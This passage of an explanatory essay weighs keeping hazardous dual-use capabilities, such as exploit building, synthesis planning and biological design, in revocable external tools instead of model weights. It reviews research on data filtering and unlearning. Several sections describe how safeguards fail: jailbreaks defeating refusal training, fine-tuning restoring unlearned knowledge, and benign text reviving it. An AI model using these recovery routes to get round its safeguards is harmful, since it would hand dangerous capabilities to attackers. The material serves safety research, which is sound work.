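# Keeping hazardous capabilities in revocable external tools rather than in model weights

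## What it means to keep a capability outside the weights

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces its own. Some of the capabilities it acquires, such as planning a chemical synthesis or developing a software exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's system), could help a person cause severe harm. Most of these hazardous capabilities are dual use, meaning that chemists, virologists and security engineers also need them for legitimate work. One proposal is to leave such a capability out of the model and supply it through an external tool, which is a program, database or specialised model that the main model calls and that runs on a server the tool's owner controls.

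Developers have a reason to keep a hazardous capability outside a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned: nobody can call the weights back once they are published. If the capability is in a tool on a server, the server's owner can refuse further requests, from one user or from everybody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a published model down. That stops many casual users, but a determined one can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer can't force a fix onto those copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) applies the same fact to trade law. Because developers lose control at publication, export controls have to work at other points.

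The asymmetry matters more as downloadable models catch up with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. A hazardous capability that appears in a closed model today will probably appear in a downloadable one within about a year, unless someone acts to keep it out.

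### Weights, context and tool calls

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model makes a prediction on an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is a little better. In the largest stage, pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It adjusts the same weights and costs far less, which makes it useful both to a hospital that wants a model for medical notes and to someone who wants to undo a safeguard.

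A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. What changes is the context, which is the text the model receives, including the question, any attached documents and the results of tool calls. To call a tool, the model typically writes a request in an agreed format, such as a database query. Software around the model sends the request to the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the server's owner sees every request and can decline any of them.

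A model can draw on information in its weights or in its context. Every copy of the model includes the information in the weights. Information in the context comes from outside, and the model no longer has it when a new conversation starts, though the user may have saved it. Researchers distinguish the two sources by asking questions in closed-book tests, which give the model no passage containing the answer, and open-book tests, which do.

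Users reach a hosted model over a network, and the developer keeps the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, copy them and change them. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to fully open release. At one of the middle levels, some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a service, so customers can alter the model without receiving its weights.

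### The proposal

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing text about dual-use biology from the training data, a method called data filtering. The models did poorly on closed-book questions about the missing material but well on open-book questions, because they could use a passage when given one. This is a weakness for an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can supply the passage.

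In a four-sentence footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a use for this weakness. The provider of a hosted model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge when serving a trusted user, such as a vetted virologist, and withhold the database from everyone else. Other users would then get little dual-use help from the same model. The experiments did not include such a database, and at that stage the idea rested only on the observation that a filtered model can use what it reads.

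*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier approach that used two models. Everyday users would get a model that had undergone unlearning, which changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, would get the unrestricted original. A complete set of hazardous weights would therefore remain on the developer's machines, where a thief could copy it.

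Maintaining versions of a model with and without a hazardous capability is expensive if the developer filters the training data rather than using unlearning, because each version needs its own training run. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the AI company Anthropic considers this cost prohibitive for the largest models. Its researchers have been testing removable modules instead, which are sets of weights that each hold one kind of knowledge and that a developer can delete. An external database is a simpler way to avoid the second training run, since the developer trains one filtered model and turns its connection to the database on or off. However, someone could still steal the database, and it would then be as hard to recall as stolen weights.

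A database supplies only facts. If the hazardous capability is a skill, such as working out how to exploit an unfamiliar program, the external tool would have to do that work itself.

### Three conditions

Suppose the owner of a tool ends a user's permission to use it, a step known as revocation. This protects people only if the user is then worse placed to do harm, and there are three ways it could fail. The model may still be able to do the job from its weights. The user may be able to get the same help somewhere else. Or the user may already have what they came for. Turning each failure round gives the conditions for success:

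1. The capability is absent from the weights.
2. The tool is the only practical way to get it.
3. The owner can withdraw permission in time to matter.

A model can fail to show a capability that its weights still hold, so "absent" needs a definition. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider removal complete when restoring the capability takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. If a short run of fine-tuning restores the capability with a fraction of those resources, the weights had kept most of it. Shah and colleagues regard anything that increases the resources needed as useful, particularly for hosted models, but at the time they thought that complete removal had "so far remained elusive technically".

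To first check whether a capability is absent from a model, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), built by Li and colleagues. It has several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A public exam on real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material and removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can have the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. The format also has flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, against 25% for random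 guessing. Nor does a score measure how much it would take to restore what is missing, which is central to Shah and colleagues' definition.

The condition about other routes can hold only for knowledge or skill that is hard to get in any other form, so locking a database of ordinary textbook material protects nobody. O'Brien and colleagues note that where a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the search tool directly, so the model probably adds little. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing for finding and reconciling dozens of scattered papers, which a capable model can do faster than most people. The tool's owner also cannot control whether the condition continues to hold. If another developer releases an open-weight model with the same capability, locking such tools immediately loses most of its value.

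Revoking a user's access stops future requests but does not undo the answers already given. The owner therefore has to notice the misuse, decide what to do and cut the user off before the user has extracted the useful part. That looks feasible for a task that takes weeks of exchanges with a specialised model. It mostly is not feasible when a user can get the critical fact from a database on the first afternoon, and protection then depends on whom the owner approved for access.

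### Why refusals and classifiers are different

Developers of hosted models already restrict hazardous capabilities with refusal training and classifiers, but both methods leave the knowledge in the model's weights. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests with suitable refusals, or on pairs of answers with the better one labeled, until it tends to refuse. Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.

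Shah and colleagues review evidence that refusal training has a shallow effect. One group concluded that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper around capabilities the model already has, and another found that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards, therefore remain possible. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half, given ten attempts.

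Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it, and they count refusal training and system-level guardrails as suppression. They also sort controls into three layers, according to whether they act on the training data, the weights or the system around the model. Moving a capability into a gated tool combines controls from more than one layer. Clearing the capability from the weights is meant to remove it, while the gate in front of the tool is a system-level guardrail, like a classifier, and an attacker can get past it too. The gate also doesn't meet Siddiqui and colleagues' standard for capability control, a hard limit that applies in every context, because it is designed to let some people through.

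Keeping a hazardous capability outside the weights makes a successful jailbreak less harmful. A jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals gives the attacker access to any hazardous knowledge in the weights, but if the weights lack that knowledge and the model has no connection to the tool, the attacker gets a compliant model that cannot help much. Li and colleagues make the same argument for unlearning.

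Two models from June 2026 illustrate the more familiar arrangement, in which the capability is in the weights and safeguards limit who can use it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public, automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic can loosen or tighten the safeguards without retraining the model, and it can revoke a customer's access by closing their account. But because the underlying model is the same, anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have the capabilities of Mythos 5.

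### Three adversaries

Whether the conditions hold depends on who is trying to break them.

An ordinary user of a hosted model can send text, attach documents and, with some providers, fine-tune the model through a service. The developer can monitor all of this and react.

Someone who holds the weights, whether by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, faces no such supervision. They can fine-tune the model, remove filters and connect it to any database they like. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

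Someone who misuses or steals an approved account starts out with access to the tool. This person could be a vetted researcher with bad intentions or a stranger with that researcher's password.

| Adversary | Capability absent from the weights | Tool is the only practical way | Permission withdrawn in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | At risk if the developer only suppressed the capability: a jailbreak or the fine-tuning service may bring it out | At risk: the user can paste in hazardous text from elsewhere | Not at risk: the user has no permission to lose |
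| Someone who holds the weights | Most at risk: further training may restore the capability | At risk: this person can attach a substitute tool | Not at risk: they do not depend on permission |
| Someone who misuses or steals an approved account | Little added risk | At risk if they copy out the tool's contents and pass them on | Most at risk: they may finish before the owner notices |

O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to hosted models because of what people can do once they hold a model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model can still put a tool on a server and refuse requests, but cannot stop anyone from building a replacement and connecting it to a downloaded copy of the model. The remaining protection depends on how hard the replacement is to build. A list of published facts, for example, would be much easier to replace than a specialised model trained on years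 of private laboratory data.

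## Choosing which capabilities can be moved

A developer who is considering moving a hazardous capability out of the weights can start with four questions:

1. Does the capability consist of specific facts or data, or of general skill? Facts are usually easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows.
2. Could a capable model derive it from knowledge that has to stay in the weights? If so, removing it achieves little.
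3. Can outsiders already get an equivalent tool? If so, a lock mainly inconveniences honest users.
4. How many legitimate users need it? An owner can vet a few hundred virologists, but not every programmer.

The best candidate for an external tool is a body of data that nobody can work out by reasoning, that nobody else offers and that few people need. A developer can usually rule out a capability if a model can derive it or a stranger can download it. Having many legitimate users is a weaker reason to rule one out, since it only means that controlling access takes more staff time and leads to more wrongly refused requests. The developer has to repeat this assessment with each new model, because models and rival tools improve.

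### Facts and skills

A fact, such as the yield of a particular reaction or the genetic sequence of a particular virus, usually appears in a small number of documents, so a developer can find them, leave them out of the training data and load them into a database. A skill isn't contained in any such set of documents. When a model works out why a program crashes, it draws on most of what it has learned about programs, and leaving out every page about hacking would remove only a little of that knowledge.

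Most hazardous capabilities combine different components, so the developer has to separate them and ask the four questions about each one.

Skills are hard to remove because harmful and harmless tasks use the same parts of the model. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), the two kinds of task share vocabulary, sentence constructions and reasoning pathways, so a change to the weights that weakens one also weakens the other. Researchers call this overlap "entanglement".

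In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested directly whether entanglement causes the damage. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In five of them, they confined what the model learned from biology articles to a small reserved part of the network, for a share of the training that ranged from a fifth to all of it. This left biology less entangled with other knowledge. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the side effects at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the methods, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one. Under the third, their advantage was small and the error ranges overlapped. The models lost more knowledge of subjects close to biology, such as medicine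 and chemistry, than of distant ones.

So the subject matter alone doesn't determine how entangled a capability is, and a developer can reduce the entanglement by training differently. But the experiment covered encyclopedia articles, which are mostly facts, and measured how well the models predicted text, so it is weaker evidence about a skill like debugging.

Facts can also be entangled with one another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that how closely a fact is linked to others affects what leaks out after unlearning. The original relationship weakened under one unlearning method and reversed under another. A developer can measure the links beforehand, but can't draw conclusions from them without knowing which unlearning method will be used.

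### Rebuilding a forbidden concept from permitted ones

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing a concept fails if the model keeps the pieces that make it up. They illustrate this with a toy world that has six basic features, which they call axioms, and three concepts built from them, which they call theorems:

- Cat = Ear + Eye + Tail
- Tiger = Cat + Big + Striped
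- Zebra = Big + Striped + Gallops

Suppose a developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has Cat, Big and Striped, so a user who describes a big, striped cat can get it to reason about tigers, even if it has no word for them. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete one of the concepts that make up a tiger, and any such deletion would damage a permitted concept. Deleting Big or Striped would ruin the model's understanding of zebras, and deleting Ear, Eye or Tail would ruin its understanding of cats.

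The same reasoning applies to a model that never learned the concept. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every mention of the word "bomb" from the training data but wants the model to help with school chemistry. The model has never seen the word, yet it may know enough chemistry to work out what a user is describing. No unlearning method can do better than never having trained on the material, so they all have the same problem. Developers also can't easily foresee which combinations of harmless knowledge will be harmful, so they can't draw up a complete list of what to remove, even if they were willing to accept the damage.

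This is a good argument, but the toy world makes it look stronger than it is, because every feature of the tiger also belongs to some permitted animal. If identifying a tiger also required a measurement found only in one zoologist's notebook and irrelevant to cats and zebras, the developer could leave the notebook out without making the model worse at identifying those animals. The model could not infer the measurement from what it knows about stripes. Whether a real capability can be moved therefore depends largely on whether it has an ingredient that is essential to the harmful use, useless for most permitted uses and impossible to infer.

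Shumailov and colleagues offered no experiments, and they acknowledged that some tasks can't be solved perfectly from a description. Long practical tasks are more likely than toy concepts to be among them. One line is enough to define a tiger, while a laboratory procedure may have dozens of steps, many of which depend on measurements, equipment and experience with the materials. If a model derives each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a 50-step plan is entirely right about 8% of the time.

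That calculation assumes that mistakes go unnoticed until the end. In software, a model can run its code, see it fail and try again within seconds, so errors don't accumulate in the same way. In a laboratory, a failed step may set the work back by weeks, and the result may not show what went wrong. Derivation should therefore work much better for exploits than for chemistry or biology, and the available evidence suggests that it does. Anthropic's discussion of exploit benchmarks quotes a comment that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, carried out an exploit "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model has important limitations on long research tasks it carries out alone, where the company expects the most substantial risks. Anthropic's *System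 Card* (2026) for the same model identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons.

### Lowering cyber ability while keeping coding ability

Exploit development is the hardest test of whether a capability can be separated, because writing software and breaking it require many of the same skills. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Its cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

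Better coding without better hacking is what we would expect if the separation had worked. But the announcement did not describe the method or compare the model with a version trained without it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the effort held the cyber score down or the score would have stayed flat anyway.

For the next two models in the series, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic took the simpler course of not training on cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved substantially at them all the same, and Anthropic attributes this to the model becoming more capable in general. It gives the same explanation for the cyber skills of another model, Claude Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 system card has results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, with safeguards turned off for the cyber tests:

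| Task | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving real software engineering problems (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% (Fable 5, the same underlying model) |
| Making at least some progress on finding and exploiting a flaw in open-source software (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Building a complete exploit in the same test | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
| Building a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
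| Completing a multi-stage attack scenario (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at ordinary software engineering and at finding flaws, but much worse at turning flaws into exploits. Finding a flaw mostly requires reading code carefully, which any good programming model has to do. Building an exploit takes additional, more specialised skills, some of which did not come with general improvement.

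However, the success rate on the Firefox test rose about sixfold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without any training on cyber tasks. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is hard to interpret because Anthropic has not published results for one model trained both with and without cyber tasks, so Mythos 5 could be ahead for other reasons. The gap also nearly disappears in some tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and judged it similar to Mythos 5. The snapshot completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts.

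Trends across developers also show cyber and coding ability rising together. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The evaluation group METR put the equivalent figure for software engineering at 4.2 months. These similar rates don't prove that one ability produces the other, since models were improving at almost everything in that period. The estimates also rest on a small number of models. The trends are consistent with entanglement, but the Opus 5 results are better evidence for it.

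In contrast, *TOSSS* (2026) found that models specialised for coding did not necessarily do well at choosing secure code over vulnerable code. Scores ranged from near-random to consistently strong. But scores generally improved when the prompt mentioned security, so a low-scoring model may often have the skill but not apply it unprompted. An attacker would ask about security explicitly, so the test doesn't show that a strong coding model lacks the skills an attacker wants.

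### The case for partial separation

Evidence so far suggests that a developer who tries to remove a skill will often remove only part of it. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that dual-use knowledge and re-derivation limit what developers can achieve, but still expect imperfect controls to make a meaningful difference. Few attackers have unlimited time and money, and some will give up or make mistakes if the work gets harder.

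Some experimental evidence supports this. When Anthropic and its collaborators tested removable modules in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, getting around the removal took relatively more computing power as the models grew. The team measured only how well the models predicted text, and warned that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. But if the trend holds at larger sizes, partial separation would become more useful as models get bigger.

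A given reduction matters more when a failed attempt takes more time and materials. The Firefox results suggest that, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need roughly eleven attempts per working exploit with Opus 4.8, two with Opus 5 and just over one with Mythos 5. The difference between one attempt and two hardly matters to someone who can leave a program running overnight. The weaker model probably fails every time on some flaws, so the difference would be larger on the hardest targets. In a laboratory, where each attempt uses up materials and weeks of work, doubling the number of attempts is a real obstacle. Partial separation therefore likely gives more protection in chemistry and biology than in software.

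### Three worked cases

**Exploit development** is mainly a skill, and a capable model can derive much of it from ordinary programming. External tools could hold the specialised parts: collections of exploit techniques, details of unpublished flaws, and perhaps a separate model trained to build exploits. The ability to read code, debug it and understand how a computer manages memory would have to stay in the weights, because the model would be a poor programming assistant without it.

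Finding flaws fails on the other two questions as well. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found just one more flaw, of low severity. Developers everywhere also need to find flaws to fix them.

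Building exploits is a better candidate. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a set of benchmarks that mostly measure this ability, so in June 2026 outsiders had no easy equivalent. Fewer people need it, although defenders use working exploits to confirm suspected flaws. Anthropic makes roughly the same distinction in Opus 5. Every user can look for flaws in source code, which the company regards as part of ordinary secure development. Classifiers block exploit generation unless the user has joined a verification programme, but the skill remains in the weights.

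Defining hazardous capabilities too broadly interferes with legitimate work. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in science, engineering and computing, Anthropic found that the safety classifiers of Fable 5 intervened in 26% of trials, while the narrower classifiers of Opus 5 intervened in 4%. Someone who moved the same capabilities into a locked tool would face a similar problem, and would have to approve many users or leave their tasks unfinished.

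**Synthesis planning** is easier to separate from the model. A planning program starts from the molecule a chemist wants and works backwards through known reactions until it reaches ingredients a laboratory can buy. It needs records of which reactions work under which conditions, and a search procedure to choose among the routes. Both can be kept on a server. The language model only has to turn the chemist's request into a query and explain the answer.

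General chemistry would stay in the weights, since students, teachers and drug developers all rely on it. Models are also getting better at it. Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's internal organic chemistry test, which includes working out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. A model with good general chemistry can suggest plausible synthesis routes without any database. But it lacks chemistry's closest equivalent to the zoologist's notebook, the record of which plausible routes failed when somebody tried them.

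Much of that record is in published papers, however, and chemists can already use planning software without a language model, so restricting ordinary reaction data would achieve very little. It would be more useful to move unpublished results on hazardous classes of compounds and the ability to search for routes to them. Many chemists need a planner, but very few need one for those compounds, so it would make sense to leave the tool open for most molecules and require approval for the rest. The owner can do this because every request to a planner specifies its target, whereas a model that plans from its own weights has no comparable checkpoint.

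**Biological design** is already partly outside language models. Specialised models such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA sequences, can propose or assess new ones. They learn statistical patterns from very large datasets, and a language model could not reconstruct those patterns by reasoning from a biology textbook. A general model that calls such a model as a tool would keep general biology in its own weights, along with the ability to read papers, plan experiments and interpret the tool's output.

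This is the strongest of the three cases on the first two questions, and few enough specialists need the most sensitive design tools that an owner could vet them. The difficulty is that Evo 2's weights are already public, so putting a copy behind a login would protect nobody. Restricting access can work only for a model with abilities that public models lack, for example because it was trained on data that others don't have.

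Even then, the separation may weaken over time. Opus 5 scored 7.7 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as predicting how changes to a protein's sequence affect its function, so general models are getting better at work once left to specialised ones. The training data also need protection, because anyone with the sequences and enough computing power can train a replacement.

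## Taking the knowledge out of the weights by filtering and unlearning

A developer who has decided which knowledge to move can keep it out of the weights by filtering the training data, or remove it after training by unlearning. Unlearning costs far less and works on existing models and on hazards nobody foresaw. Filtering requires the developer to decide what to exclude before the most expensive stage of development, and to train again if the filter missed something important.

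Filtering is still the better choice for developers with the resources to do it, at least for language models, because knowledge kept out of training has so far proved much harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning.

### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues designed their *Deep Ignorance* filter to clear most documents with a simple keyword search and send only the rest to a classifier. A language model drew up the blocklist of search terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology that the WMDP team had collected. Any training document with fewer than two of those terms goes straight into the training data, as about 92% of the pre-training documents did. The classifier is a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material, so an article that mentions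 pathogens only in passing can still get through. Because the classifier reads fewer than a tenth of the documents, running it took an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

The classifier keeps harmless documents that the blocklist flagged from being removed, but a developer who cares more about catching every hazardous document can leave it out. The team did this for its strong filter, which removed everything the blocklist flagged, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The weak filter differed only in annealing, the last stage of training, when the model sees a smaller set of high-quality and specialised text. In that stage, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

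The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models twice on a little of the remaining text.

The team tested the models closed-book on two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions. The first left out every question that three other models could get right from the options alone. The filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method. The second version presented the options separately, and the team checked which one the model rated as most probable. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The team found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

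The more important test was whether further training could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP team's collection of dual-use documents for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

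The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the text to train on, because WMDP cost over $200,000 to produce and contains only proxies for hazardous knowledge. That argument is reasonable for a novice but much weaker for a government laboratory, which may already have a library of such text.

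Fine-tuning on the documents also helps an attacker less than it seems because, as with a search tool, a person who has the documents can read them. It helps most when there is too much to read or when the attacker wants the model to combine the documents' contents.

Filtering works better on some things than on others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that some of their models became easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering suits the facts and data that are also the best candidates for an external tool, but would probably work less well on skills.

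The team also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, aiming to misinform the models rather than just leave them ignorant. This brought no clear benefit. In many cases the filtered models' scores went up, perhaps because the false documents taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### How unlearning disturbs a topic

The simplest form of unlearning runs training in reverse. Ordinary training makes a piece of text more probable, and gradient ascent makes a chosen body of text, the forget set, less probable. On its own this soon damages everything else the model can do, so developers usually add ordinary training on a retain set, which covers what the model should keep. If *L* is the model's error on each set, the training minimises

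*L* = −*L*(forget) + *L*(retain).

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the WMDP team published with its benchmark, works on the inside of the network. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to produce an answer. RMU trains the model towards two goals at once. When the model reads text from the forget set, the activations at certain layers should move towards a random direction. When it reads other text, they should stay close to what they were in the original model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write this as

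*L* = *L*(misdirect) + *L*(preserve),

where each term is the average squared distance between the activations and their target. A question about virology then reaches the later layers as something close to noise, and the model answers badly.

Circuit breaking also preserves the activations on harmless text, but it differs on harmful text, where it pushes the activations until they are orthogonal to the original ones, leaving nothing along the original direction. Developers make these changes in adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to chosen layers.

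Both methods interfere with how the model processes a topic, without requiring the developer to find and erase the weights that hold a fact. As a result, a model that has undergone circuit breaking also struggles to use hazardous text that a user pastes in, whereas a filtered model can use it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking and found that this gave the broadest protection. The combination held up better than filtering alone when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt or disturbed the activations directly. But if unlearning only interferes with processing, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

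### Telling hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove a set of facts from a model, and an attacker then fine-tunes the model on the same facts. If the model can recite them afterward, the attacker may have recovered knowledge that was still in the weights or may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished these explanations by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some, and tested it on the others. Learning the year of a treaty doesn't help a model guess the year of an unrelated earthquake, so if the model gets better at the facts it wasn't retrained on, that knowledge must have survived unlearning.

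Their definition of deletion is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has deleted the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct, apart from random variation in training. In the notation of information theory, with *θ* for the original weights, *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning and *Y* for the answer, the condition is

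*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

which means that the weights carry no information about the answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. For each set of facts, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate was its accuracy divided by that of the original model after the same retraining. This rate was at least 88% under every method for the three sets that contained facts from pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In one test, they applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining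 still brought back the dates.

A fourth set gave a different result. The researchers invented names and birthdays, taught them to the model through fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Knowledge that a model acquires in fine-tuning seems to be shallower and easier to remove. That casts doubt on many other unlearning results, because the popular TOFU benchmark also consists of facts about 200 fictitious authors, and researchers usually add these facts by fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on what a model learned in pre-training.

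The test can't prove that knowledge was deleted, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also can't assess a skill such as coding, because practice on one part of a skill helps with the rest. A developer who tries to make a model unlearn exploit development therefore has no equally clean way to check whether the unlearning worked.

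### Relearning from harmless text

Retraining an unlearned model can bring hidden knowledge back even when the retraining text isn't hazardous. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained unlearned models on the removed text, on related text that the models were meant to keep, or on unrelated text. All three restored the knowledge, the removed text fastest. In one experiment, a variant of gradient ascent lowered a model's accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and one round of retraining on that text returned it to about 77%. This recovery alone would be weak evidence that the knowledge had been hidden, since a model that had never seen the text would also learn from it. But the researchers also found that the models' activations had remained largely intact after unlearning.

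Xu and colleagues classify unlearning results by whether retraining reverses the forgetting and whether the unlearning damages the rest of the model. Developers want permanent forgetting with no other damage, but the researchers found only one apparent case of it. The other cases of permanent forgetting came with a lasting collapse of the whole model after many removal requests in a row. A developer who unlearns new hazards one at a time as they are discovered could run into the same problem.

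Researchers used to think that harmless text revives forgotten knowledge when it covers the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more. They made a model unlearn the names of certain fictitious authors from TOFU, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked about the same authors' birthplaces, occupations and so on. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. To measure how alike two sentences *s* and *t* are in form, they counted the fewest single-character changes *d* that turn one into the other:

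similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer sentence).

On average, the set of questions about the same authors scored 0.23 against the forgotten questions, and the set with the same wording scored 0.45. Under all three unlearning methods tested, the questions with the same wording revived more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did. In one setting, the questions about the same authors revived none, even after many steps.

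The TOFU facts came from fine-tuning, so that experiment may not show how pre-training knowledge behaves. But Yoon and colleagues also repeated an older study, which had used WMDP and other material and found that text on the same subject revived the most knowledge. The older study's sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave each model the same number of training steps, same-subject text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter part of the study, meaningless filler text revived about as much as passages about the books.

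This result is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. In principle, a customer who trains the model on thousands of exam questions about tax law could restore hazardous answers that it had unlearned in exam format. The customer wouldn't intend this, and a check of the training data would find nothing suspicious. The researchers propose rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning. In their tests, this reduced relearning from harmless text and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

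### Distilling an unlearned model

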